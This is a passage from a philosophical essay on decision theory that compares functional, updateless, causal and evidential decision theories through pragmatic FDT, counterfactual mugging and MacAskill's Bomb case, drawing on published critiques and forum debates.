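In 2026, a defender of FDT proposed a "pragmatic" version that gives up on saying when two algorithms are really the same. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world whose inputs and outputs she can match with those of her own decision process. If f is her process and g is the other one, a translation φ makes them equivalent when

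φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

for every relevant input x. That is, translating her output gives the same result as translating the input and running the other process on it. MacAskill's calculators pass this test, since φ only has to add or remove a minus sign, and it doesn't matter what the sign means abroad. The match needn't cover everything the two processes do. For twins, it is enough that both cooperate or both defect.

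For each match, she works out the best policy on the assumption that the other process will follow suit, and weights the result by her probability that the match is real. If r is her probability that her opponent matches her, the advantage of cooperating with the payoffs above is

999,000r − 1,000(1 − r) = 1,000,000r − 1,000

so she cooperates whenever r is above one in a thousand. If no match beats the original act, she keeps to CDT. Against the lesion or a predictor who goes by nationality, she finds nothing she can use, so she smokes or takes both boxes. Against a simulator she one-boxes. If she could tell whether she was inside the simulation, she would one-box there and two-box in reality. The switching points that MacAskill finds arbitrary are, on this proposal, the points where a usable match appears or disappears.

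The agent finds matches by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, trying many inputs to look for one on which the two processes disagree, or checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. This also resolves the US economy case, because nobody has found a match there that she could exploit.

But the proposal still relies on the counterfactual. A single game has only one relevant input, so any opponent who happens to cooperate matches a cooperating agent on it. To rule out luck, the agent needs to know what the opponent would have done if she had decided otherwise. Tests on other inputs provide good evidence about this but don't define it. Under the proposal, agents who differ in their ability to find matches will rightly make different choices. A predictor could also defeat the procedure by rewarding the agent for choosing her second-best option.

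Near-copies are also difficult. Bentham's Bulldog asks what would happen to a brother's choice, or to that of the next version of an AI model, if the agent's own function returned a different output. The 80% correlation in the earlier example might mean that the opponent runs her function with random errors, or that he runs a different function that usually agrees with hers. FDT gives her a reason to cooperate in the first case but might give her none in the second, even though both opponents would have the same record of agreeing with her.

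### Separating the policy from the act

The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues clarify what FDT adds to CDT. In an ordinary causal graph, the agent's decision is one node. A mechanised graph gives every variable a second node for the mechanism that produces it. For a decision, that mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In the mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on this rule, even though the forecast comes before the decision.

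MacDermott and colleagues draw the twins' dilemma in two ways. Both players have the same source code, which compiles into a policy for each. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause of the two policies, and changing the agent's policy leaves her twin's as it was. In the logical graph, changing her policy means changing how that code compiles everywhere, so an arrow leads from her policy to her twin's. On this account, FDT differs from CDT in two ways. The agent chooses a rule without conditioning on what she has observed, as in UDT, and she uses the logical graph. Taking the differences one at a time gives six theories:

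| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent who follows updateless CDT needs only ordinary causation to justify one-boxing in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to her rule. Of the three problems, the twins' dilemma is the only one in which she and a follower of FDT choose differently. Someone persuaded by Newcomb's problem or the hitchhiker problem therefore doesn't yet have a reason to accept logical causation.

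The graphs don't show when to draw the logical arrow, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. In principle, we could learn what a causal reasoner needs to know by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, and what an evidential reasoner needs to know by watching those agents choose. An FDT reasoner needs to know how the world would differ if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere, and nobody can yet say what observations would reveal that.

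They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It requires only correlations, and it seems to disagree with FDT only on questionable problems such as the smoking lesion. Bentham's Bulldog says FDT collapses into this theory. Someone who follows it would cooperate with her twin, but she would also one-box against a predictor who looked only for a gene.

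## Counterfactual mugging: choosing a policy before the facts are known

In counterfactual mugging, a case from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an agent who pays gets nothing in return, and she knows this when she pays. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells her that he has just tossed a fair coin and that it landed tails, so he asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay him after tails. She had never heard of the game before, and she will never see him again. By contrast, the traveller who pays her driver loses $1,000 but survives, and twins who cooperate get $1 million each.

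| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| She would refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But the agent hears about the game and the result together, and by then paying can only lose her $100. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no good effects. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows that the coin landed tails, and paying is evidence only that she will be $100 poorer. Both would have approved of paying if asked before the toss, which is why LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* classes both theories as dynamically inconsistent. With some warning, the agent could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing.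 Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game too late.

Gauthier's later argument for paying the driver doesn't apply here. The traveller at the cash machine can still think that her disposition to pay made her life go better, but an agent who sees tails knows that her willingness to pay can only cost her $100. So someone could pay the driver for Gauthier's reasons and still refuse the mugger.

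One of Nesov's readers suggested imagining that the coin had landed heads. The predictor tells the agent that he would have given her $10,000, but he predicted that she would have refused to pay after tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. The reader concluded that if she wants to be that sort of person, she had better pay when the coin lands tails. Parfit and Chappell attacked this step from a useful disposition to a rational act, and it is no less doubtful here than in the desert case.

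Another reader offered an everyday version. A prize company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Several people thought you should pay him back, but that intuition gives little support to paying a stranger you will never meet again. You will go on living near Bob and want him to do such favours again. It also isn't clear that he would have withheld the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

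### How an updateless agent decides

Updateless decision theory gives a reason to pay that doesn't rely on the value of having a disposition. Counterfactual mugging is the first example in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai treats the agent as a program that takes in all her memories and sense data and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs her program at one or more points. With Nesov's coin (Dai has the predictor ask for money after heads), she decides as follows, assuming that she starts with $100:

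1. She describes the world as a program with two branches, heads and tails, and gives each a weight of 0.5.
2. She looks for every place where her output on seeing tails makes a difference. In the tails branch, it determines whether she hands over the money. In the heads branch, the predictor's forecast depends on it.
3. She works out what each output would lead to in both branches. If she pays, she ends up with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If she refuses, she has $100 either way.
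4. She returns the better output, which is to pay.

She never deletes the heads branch because she has seen tails. Dai points out that explicit updating is usually unnecessary. If her output makes no difference in some branch, that branch adds the same amount to every option's score, so she can ignore it without setting its probability to zero. The heads branch matters here only because the predictor's forecast depends on her output. He needn't be very accurate, since paying scores higher if it makes him more than one percentage point more likely to forecast payment.

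In 2010 Dai found that scoring one output at a time can fail. Suppose someone has copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees her own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. Copy 1 finds that both options are worth nothing if she thinks copy 2 would match her choice, and $10 if she thinks copy 2 would do the opposite. Either way, the options tie. If she breaks the tie by choosing A, copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

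The original procedure is now known as UDT 1.0, and the revised one, which McAllister writes out formally, as UDT 1.1. Under UDT 1.1, each copy ignores her number at first and compares the four possible policies. "Always A" and "always B" are worth nothing, while "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2" are worth $10 to each copy. Both copies go through the list in the same order, settle on the first of the two good policies, and only then look up what it assigns to their own number. They therefore choose differently, and each collects $10. This works because the copies share an order for breaking ties, which two strangers might not. In counterfactual mugging, the agent chooses only after tails, so both versions of UDT lead her to pay.

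### Where the prior and the evidence come apart

An agent who ranks policies by her prior still acts on what she sees. Demski made this point in response to an example in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where someone who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich has found that she prefers hummus. Demski added that ordering avocado after this discovery is a bad choice even when judged by the prior.

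We can see why by splitting a policy's score into one term for each thing she might observe. If her policy doesn't affect what she observes, the score is

EU(f) = Σ P(x) · V(x, f)

where f is the policy, P(x) the prior probability of observing x, and V(x, f) the average utility she gets when she observes x and follows f. With the numbers used earlier, she had a 30% chance of turning out to prefer hummus, her favourite sandwich is worth 10 and the other is worth 4. The hummus term is therefore 0.3 × 10 = 3 if she orders hummus on discovering this and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if she orders avocado. What she orders in that state has no effect on the other term, so she can maximise each term separately, and doing so gives the same result as updating.

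In counterfactual mugging, the terms are connected because what she gets after heads depends on what she would do after tails. A policy of paying lowers the tails term by $50 and raises the heads term by $5,000, so she can't find the best policy by looking at the tails term alone.

Demski also explains that UDT does best in the sense that it gets the highest expected utility under the agent's own prior. He thinks this is clear for any problem that can be drawn as a single-player game tree, although multiplayer games and uncertainty about logic are harder. Game theorists often require a strategy to be the best one from every point in the tree onwards, which they call subgame optimality. UDT requires only that the strategy be best from the start.

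By this standard, a procedure that leads the agent to pay is more rational in this case than one that leads her to refuse, since paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero. But UDT is defined as maximising expected utility by the prior, so it could hardly do worse than its rivals on that measure. CDT does just as well by its own measure, the expected effects of the act at the time of choice. Demski denies that UDT and its rivals are in the same position, because followers of CDT and EDT would often switch to another procedure if they could.

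He also compares someone who objects to a policy's result in one unlucky case to a gambler who calls a good bet irrational after seeing the dice. The comparison works less well for counterfactual mugging. The gambler bet while she could still win, but the predictor asks the agent for $100 after telling her that she has lost. The agent never made a bet, so refusing to pay isn't a complaint about one. Demski responds by evaluating the agent from before the toss, in line with his view that a problem should say how agents come to face it.

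### A wrong prior

Let p be the agent's prior probability of heads. Paying is then worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

and it is the better policy when p is above about 0.0099. This leaves a lot of room for error. If her prior is 0.5 and the true chance of heads is only 5%, she is still right to pay.

But suppose that the coin lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. Her policy of paying then loses her an average of $89.90 a game. If she began certain that every toss was fair, she will keep paying no matter how many tails she sees. An agent who updates might be just as wrong about the coin but would lose nothing here, because she refuses to pay whenever she sees tails.

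A less dogmatic prior helps. Suppose she begins with a 10% probability that the coin has this bias and a 90% probability that it is fair. A policy can depend on the record of earlier tosses, so she can decide what to do if the first twenty all land tails and the predictor asks for money after the twenty-first. A fair coin would very rarely produce such a record. Under her prior, the possibility that the coin is fair adds less than half a cent to the score of a policy of paying at that point, while the possibility that it is biased subtracts about $8.81. The best policy is therefore to refuse. An updateless agent can learn from experience as long as her prior did not rule out the truth.

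Suppose the predictor returns every week and makes the same offer about the same toss. By her prior, heads and tails are still equally likely and paying is still worth $4,950 each week, so she pays. After a year she has paid $5,200, knowing from the start that the coin landed tails. By UDT's standard she has made no mistake, because the same policy would have made her $520,000 if the coin had landed heads. This is much harder to accept than paying once, and a more open-minded view of how coins behave doesn't help, since she is right that the coin was fair.

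### Whose prior?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. The agent gets it from the predictor, who tells her that the coin was fair and how it landed at the same time, so she never knew about the bet while thinking heads as likely as tails. The 0.5 might be the physical chance of heads, or the probability that a well-informed adviser would have used before the toss.

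For a machine, the relevant probability might be the designer's. In the discussion of his 2009 essay, Dai considered the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Given unlimited time, the creator would fill in a table with the best output for every possible input. Someone writing the program before the toss would want it to pay. A person has no such table, and it isn't obvious why she should defer to one.

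She could instead use the beliefs she really had that morning. It doesn't matter that she would have thought the game extremely unlikely. If she gave it a one in a billion chance, being a payer was worth a billionth of $4,950, which is still more than nothing. What matters is which other strange games she should have considered. One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. Let q be the prior probability that, if the agent meets either of them, she meets No-mega:

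Payer: 4,950(1 − q)

Refuser: 10,000q

Refusing is the better policy if q is above about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, paying scores $2,475 and refusing $5,000.

The readers disagreed about whether this matters once Omega has appeared. One said that the agent can then ignore No-mega, because he is almost certainly not around. But No-mega pays in situations where Omega never appears, and an updateless agent still counts those situations. Her choice in front of Omega therefore depends on the probability she originally gave to meeting No-mega instead. Nesov can stipulate that No-mega doesn't exist, and then paying has the higher expected utility under the stated prior. Outside a thought experiment, nobody supplies that prior, and people could reasonably disagree about q by far more than it would take to change whether she should pay.

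### Revising the prior without updating on the coin

An agent may also never have thought of No-mega when she settled on her policy. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents who have not thought of a relevant possibility, rather than agents who merely think it unlikely. They worry that early AI systems, aware of only a few of the possibilities, might rush to commit themselves before their rivals do. In their version of updatelessness, an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility revises her prior, then uses the revised prior to reconsider her plan.

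Suppose the agent has only considered Omega and plans to pay. She then reads about No-mega and decides that she should have thought the two equally likely. Refusing is better under her revised prior, so she changes her plan. Learning that the coin landed tails would not change her plan, because she already knew that it might. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by Demski in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

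This also suggests that the prior to use is the one the agent would have had that morning if she had thought of the game. But it is often hard to separate a new idea from new evidence. People usually think of a possibility because something suggested it, and the agent has to estimate how likely she would have been to think of it without that event. The revision doesn't obviously help with the weekly mugging either, since she had thought of tails from the beginning. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied remarks in passing that the repair probably doesn't work.

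Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, argued in 2024 that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to implement updatelessness. Among other things, he worried that an agent's early beliefs could trap her in a bad policy. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because learning something doesn't stop her from coordinating with the versions of herself who would have learned something else. When somebody else doubted that such a stable agent could do predictably badly, Soto answered that she never does as judged by her own prior, but that there are many reasons to doubt that rational decision-making amounts to maximising by a prior.

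Soto's answer seems right. In the weekly mugging, judged by her prior, learning that the coin landed tails does the agent no harm, yet she keeps paying for the sake of an outcome she knows didn't occur. Yudkowsky's argument shows that her policy is consistent, but not that her prior is good.

### Heads that were never possible

In a postscript, Nesov supposes that the coin is deterministic and that, even if quantum physics produces many branching worlds, it lands tails in practically all of them. The predictor would then never have considered giving anyone $10,000, and the probability of 0.5 describes only what the agent didn't know. UDT's calculation doesn't change, because someone choosing a policy without knowing the result would still choose to pay.

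Schmied thinks this version is a problem for MacAskill's proposal to score dispositions and acts separately. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails and couldn't have landed heads, being a payer is worth −$100 to her, just as paying is. MacAskill can reply that the disposition had a high expected utility before the toss, when nobody knew the result. But this doesn't help an agent who had never thought about such games and has to decide now.

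The case is stranger still when a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the twentieth decimal digit of pi is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit might reasonably give each possibility a probability of one half. But the digit is 6, and there is no possible world in which it is odd.

In the discussion of Elias Schmied's *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Dai noted that UDT 1.0 and 1.1 do update on logical facts. The agent uses her current mathematical knowledge to work out the consequences of each output. Once she has calculated the digit, she gives the odd branch no weight and refuses to pay, though she would have agreed to pay before calculating it. So her plans are consistent over time for ordinary coins but not for digits of pi. Dai added that a later version, UDT 2, was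 an attempt to fix this, but not a very satisfying one.

It is also hard to say what the predictor would be predicting. He can easily imagine showing her a coin that landed the other way, but if he imagines telling her that the digit is odd, she might work it out in her head and find that he is wrong. Soto pointed out that there is no principled way to change only the part of her thinking that calculates the digit. Schmied suggested treating the matter as ordinary uncertainty. She can't hold the whole calculation in her mind at once, so she may have made a mistake and the digit may really be odd. By the earlier threshold, though, this would justify paying only if the chance of a mistake were at least about 1%, and anyone who has checked the digit twice can be more than 99% confident.

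### Caring about what did not happen

An agent can follow all these calculations and still say that, since the coin landed tails, she doesn't care what would have happened after heads. One reply uses a symmetrical version of the game. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays is certain to make $9,900, while someone who always refuses is certain to make nothing. So an agent who cares only about how much money she has in the actual world apparently has reason to be someone who pays.

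This is a good argument for paying in the symmetrical game, but it doesn't settle whether to pay in Nesov's version. In the symmetrical game, if the agent knows that she will make the same choice after heads as after tails, paying is evidence that the predictor will reward her, so she can pay under ordinary EDT. A causal reasoner would object that her act doesn't cause the prediction, which leads to the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem. In Nesov's version, a payer who sees tails ends up $100 poorer than a refuser who sees tails, and she receives nothing in her own world to offset the loss.

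Her values may also not fit the theory. One commenter on MacAskill's essay noted that UDT requires a utility function over whole histories of the world. Many people also care about what happens to themselves in particular, and a history doesn't specify who or when "me, here, now" is. The commenter thought this matters little when designing an AI, since the designer needn't give it such selfish values. But people plausibly have them, and a decision theory for people should arguably allow for them.

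For Schmied, the dispute is really about what exists. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, which uses a different example, describes three ways to make sense of updateless choices:

- Other branches of reality exist, and the agent's choice affects what happens there.
- There is only one reality, but her choice can make her present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead.
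- She may be an abstract computation whose output helps determine what happens in the actual world.

On the first reading, the agent who pays benefits a real person who saw the coin land heads. The third reading could also give her a reason to pay, since the actual coin might have landed heads. The second is less useful here, because paying doesn't make it less likely that the coin landed tails. Schmied allows that the agent might simply care about unreal outcomes, but doubts that anyone cares about something without believing, at some level, that it is real. The essay is part of the series *Decision theory and metaphysics* (2026), which ends by arguing that the required metaphysics is true.

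Dai replied that his 2009 essay had openly assumed that the agent is a program that cares about what happens in other programs. He had suggested taking as the default the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. But he had added that an agent might care about such structures directly, even if they don't exist. Schmied finds this alternative hard to believe. Dai thinks that updatelessness about ordinary facts fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist. He sees no comparable view for mathematical facts, since it seems senseless to say that impossible worlds exist too.

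Other readers denied that any metaphysics is necessary. One of them argued that an agent can score strategies across situations without believing that they are all real, just as we can assign probabilities to a die without believing in a separate world for each face. Schmied answered that both involve some metaphysics, but caring about alternate realities involves vastly more.

Another reader pointed out that a good poker strategy might have a player roll a die to decide whether to fold, and that nobody thinks she needs a theory of alternate realities to follow the die. Schmied replied that poker players usually play many hands and can commit themselves to a strategy in advance. A simpler objection is that when both players follow an equilibrium strategy, a player randomises only between options with the same expected payoff against her opponent's strategy. Following the die therefore doesn't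 lower her expected payoff, whereas the agent in Nesov's case gives up $100 that she could certainly have kept.

The agent can calculate the best policy without deciding whether the heads branch exists. But the result doesn't explain why she should follow that policy after the coin lands tails. For that, she needs a reason to give weight to the heads branch, either from her values or from a view about what is real.

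## The Bomb case: following the best policy to a known loss

An agent who pays in counterfactual mugging loses $100 and knows that she will get nothing for it. In the Bomb case, which MacAskill presents in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent who follows the best policy may lose her life. She faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if he predicted that she would take Right. He errs only once in a trillion trillion times. He left a note saying that he predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left.

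She is also the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her actions again, so taking Left can't improve her reputation or her results in a later game.

Under both CDT and EDT, she pays the $100 and takes Right. Under FDT, she takes Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", it would have returned "Left" in the simulation too, the predictor would have put no bomb in Left, and she would have saved $100. MacAskill finds FDT's recommendation much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

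MacAskill thinks it violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. She has no probabilities to weigh, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility. In Bomb, she can either burn to death or lose $100. MacAskill says a similar principle would cover near-certainty, in reply to the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything she observes.

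Anyone who thinks Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver once she is safely in town cannot use this principle to reject FDT's answer in Bomb, because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, paying violates it too. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a bet that works like counterfactual mugging. A predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin in which she wins $200 or loses $100, but he pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. Someone who pays her losses gains $50 a game on average, while someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never collects any winnings. MacAskill could reply, as he does about the hitchhiker, that the right disposition leads to the wrong act.

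### Two correct calculations

Assume for now that the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Let D be the value in dollars that she places on her own life. Before he makes his forecast, the two simplest policies have these expected costs:

Always take Right: $100

Always take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Taking Left is the better policy if D is below 10²⁶, or $100 trillion trillion, a threshold that Heighn, a defender of FDT, gives in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*. If she values her life at $10 million, the risk costs her 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. People accept far greater risks to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. Always taking Right would be better if she thought no amount of money could make up for any risk of burning to death, but that attitude would seem to rule out ever crossing a road.

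The natural compromise, taking Left if it is empty and Right if there is a bomb in Left, saves her almost nothing. The predictor foresees that she would take Right on seeing a bomb, so he puts one in Left, and she pays $100 unless he makes one of his very rare mistakes.

If a trillion trillion people with each disposition played the game, about one of those who would take Left even with a bomb in it would find a bomb and die, and the others would pay nothing. Of those who would take Right on seeing a bomb, all but about one would find a bomb and pay $100 each.

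| | Average cost to everyone who plays | Cost to each person who finds a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left despite the bomb | 10⁻²⁴ × D | D |
| Takes Right on seeing the bomb | Almost $100 | $100 |

Both columns are correct. We can use the averages to judge which policy she should want to have when the predictor examines her, and the losses to people who find a bomb to judge which box is better for someone who has found one. Schwarz prefers the second kind of comparison.

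MacAskill thinks that if we judge by who gets more utility, Bomb makes FDT look unmotivated. Heighn (2021) argues in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* that Left is the right choice, and adds in the comments that Bomb is an excellent argument for FDT. They disagree about which column to use, and more arithmetic won't settle that. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests, much as MacAskill does, that CDT and FDT answer different questions, with CDT concerned with the best act in a particular situation and FDT with the best algorithm over all situations.

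### Scoring the agent over the whole process

Demski doesn't think the two columns have equal standing, mainly because he thinks a problem must specify how agents come to face it. He calls this process the problem's "construction" and wants to score agents on how they deal with the whole process.

MacAskill describes the problem from the point where the bomb is already in Left. But he also gives the predictor's error rate and the rule for placing the bomb, which imply a process in which the predictor examines an agent, puts a bomb in Left or leaves it empty, and then the agent chooses. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better in this process than someone who would take Right.

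Even with the same two boxes in front of her, what the agent should do under FDT can depend on how the bomb got into Left. If a murderer puts it there whatever she is like, her decision function has no influence on the bomb, and she should take Right under FDT, as she should under CDT and EDT. Demski notes that the murderer's version and MacAskill's version are the same problem under CDT and EDT, because a bomb in Left is just as deadly in both. Under FDT they are radically different. So the disagreement is about whether how the bomb got there can give her a reason to choose one box over the other, once she knows it is there.

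Demski's rule is sensible for comparing agents, because if we looked only at people who had found a bomb, we would miss nearly all the effects of being willing to take Left. But the rule doesn't specify where the process begins. Starting with an agent who has just read the note would also be a well-specified way of putting her into the problem. Vaniver says that an FDT agent should expect to do well from the "natural" starting point, though not from every possible one. Vaniver also concedes that an agent needs some justification for considering more than the effects of her act, and that the case for this has so far been less compelling than it should be.

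Heighn tries to use Guaranteed Payoffs to support his own view. He argues that the agent makes her decision twice, first in the predictor's head and then in front of the boxes, and that the principle, if it applies at all, should apply to the first decision. However, MacAskill stated the principle for an agent who knows which state of the world she is in. When the predictor makes his forecast, he hasn't yet filled or emptied the box, so there is no such state to know.

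### Already in front of the bomb

Vaniver compares people who condemn the choice of Left to someone who hears of a plane crash and calls the passengers morons for boarding, even though their choice was reasonable given what they knew. Said Achmiz, who argued with Heighn in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, replied that the comparison doesn't apply, because the agent in Bomb isn't uncertain about anything.

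Achmiz is right about this difference. A passenger who learned at the gate that her plane was going to crash would refuse to board, and this exception would not make her general habit of flying any worse. But an exception for bombs does make the habit of taking Left worse, because the predictor would foresee it and someone who makes that exception would nearly always have to pay $100. The plane crash therefore helps explain why being someone who takes Left is a good gamble, but it doesn't help with the harder question of why such a person should still take Left after seeing the bomb.

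Heighn answered that the agent lives and pays nothing in all but one of a trillion trillion possible worlds. Achmiz replied that those worlds are no longer possible once she is looking at the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection, arguing that the agent knows she will get no benefit from taking Left and that it doesn't matter how rarely anyone ends up in her position. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* adds that an agent who already exists has no reason to care about the other agents a defender of FDT would group with her.

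One of Heighn's readers thought the two sides were interpreting the problem differently. Most people assume that the situation in a thought experiment is really happening. Someone who thinks in terms of UDT chooses a policy, which covers even observations that nobody will ever make. A computer program that takes a line of text and returns 0 or 1 may have a definite output for "green sky" even if nobody ever enters those words, and a predictor could find out that output. In the same way, there is a fact about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and the predictor can respond to it whether or not she ever sees one.

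That explains how her response to a bomb can matter when there is no bomb. It gives her a reason to take Left now only if she doubts that the bomb is real, or if she cares about what would have happened if the predictor had been right about her. If she is certain that the bomb is real and cares only about her own future, Achmiz has the better argument. Another of MacAskill's readers replied that even a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. But she didn't bind herself, and the reader who had raised the point about selfishness could see no way to answer someone who pointed this out, except by showing that such selfish values are wrong.

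### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor showed to the simulation. Several readers noticed this omission, which affects what the agent should do even under FDT.

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. She would have taken it, so the predictor should have predicted Left and put no bomb there. If the real agent finds a bomb, something has gone wrong, and the prediction did not depend on how she would respond to a bomb. Her best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. This costs her $100 about once in a trillion trillion games and never kills her. On this reading, FDT, UDT, CDT and EDT all tell her to take Right when she sees the bomb, so MacAskill's objection does not apply.

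If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the forecast does depend on how she responds to bombs, and under FDT she takes Left. She would also need to see the note. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the 2026 essay that proposed the "pragmatic" version of FDT, points out that the predictor would have to write the note before running the simulation, but can't truthfully report his prediction until he has run it. He can get round this by modelling how she would react to a note announcing that he had predicted Right. He leaves both the note and the bomb if she would take Right, and neither if she would take Left.

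If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one may wonder whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she would take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person hardly ever does. If she would take Right, both of them see a bomb, so she has an even chance of being either (assuming she counts the two equally). One reader argued that she should take Left because she is almost certainly the simulation, but that is true only if she would take Left.

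A causal reasoner who cares about what happens to the real person can't use the possibility that she is a simulation to choose a box unless she already has a view about what she will do. If she expects to take Left, she is nearly sure that she is the simulation and that her choice will keep the bomb out of the real box, so she takes Left. If she expects to take Right, switching to Left would mean running an even risk of dying for an even chance of saving the real person $100, so she takes Right.

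One argument for taking Left is that the agent might be the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog blocks this argument by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows that she is real. The blogger adds that a self-interested simulation wouldn't care what happened to the real person anyway. These are good replies to that argument, but they don't affect the argument from FDT, which requires only that the simulation and the agent compute the same function.

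Schmied published a revised version of Bomb in July 2026 that removes the ambiguity. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor forecast what the agent would do in exactly this situation, on seeing a bomb in Left, and his error rate applies to forecasts of this kind. The revision drops the simulation, which the case doesn't need. The Right box now holds a glitter bomb, which would cover the agent's living room and take hours to clean up. This works better than a $100 fee because the agent is the last person in the universe and has nothing to spend money on.

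In the revised version, the earlier policy calculation applies without any further assumption about what the predictor showed anyone. An agent who follows the best policy takes Left if she would accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to avoid a few hours of cleaning. It is a little less clear that she takes Left under FDT, because that depends, as in Newcomb's problem, on whether the predictor's method involves something like her decision function. Schmied leaves the method open, but it is hard to imagine how the predictor could be so accurate without modelling her reasoning in detail.

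Schmied compares the case to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. There, an agent who would leave the thousand behind nearly always sees a full box, so following her policy helps bring about the situation she is in. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb, and if she does see one, her policy has already failed to keep the bomb out of Left.

### Is it an answer that the case almost never arises?

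Heighn defends Left mainly on the grounds that people who would take it virtually never find a bomb. Demski similarly says that FDT, in a sense, rejects problems that are improbable by their own description, because the agent gives the bomb outcome only a trillion-trillionth of the weight when she chooses a strategy.

This is correct about how much the policy loses, but it doesn't show that the case is too unusual to worry about, because people who would take Right find a bomb practically every time. The case is rare only for people who would take Left, so anyone who says she needn't consider the bomb because she will never see it has assumed that she would take Left if she did see it.

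She would have a better reason to reject the case if the predictor were perfect. Nobody who would take Left could then find a bomb there, so a story in which she finds one and takes Left anyway would contradict itself. Demski, citing MIRI's dialogue on decisions that make bad outcomes inconsistent, thinks that making certain situations impossible for anyone who follows it can be a merit of a decision theory. But MacAskill's predictor sometimes errs, so any kind of agent could face this situation, and one who follows FDT needs some response to it.

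One of Schmied's readers asked whether an FDT agent who did find herself in front of the bomb should still follow FDT, and suspected not. Schmied, who supports FDT, agreed that its defenders need to say what she should do and why. They can consistently answer "Left", but if they answer "Right" they can't also claim the low expected loss of always taking Left, because the predictor responds to what she would really do.

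We can also change the numbers so that nobody can call the case rare. One of MacAskill's readers complained that tiny chances of terrible outcomes confuse people whatever theory they hold, and proposed replacing death with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less accurate. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* contains a similar complaint about stakes as lopsided as death against $100. Suppose the predictor is wrong 5% of the time:

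Takes Left despite the fine: 0.05 × 1,000 = $50

Takes Right on seeing the fine: 0.95 × 100 = $95

Taking Left is still the better policy, but now one in twenty of the people who follow it will find a fine in the box. Each of them pays $1,000 when they could pay $100. A fine is easier to accept than burning to death, and some of the horror in MacAskill's case clearly comes from the bomb. But the two sides still disagree, for the same reasons as before.

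A more reasonable way to use the rarity of the case is to treat the bomb as evidence that the predictor isn't what he seems. Achmiz said he would trust his own eyes over what he had heard about a long-dead predictor's record. Suppose an agent who would take Left thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the predictor puts bombs in everyone's box. If she then sees a bomb, she should consider that explanation about a million billion times more likely than an honest mistake.

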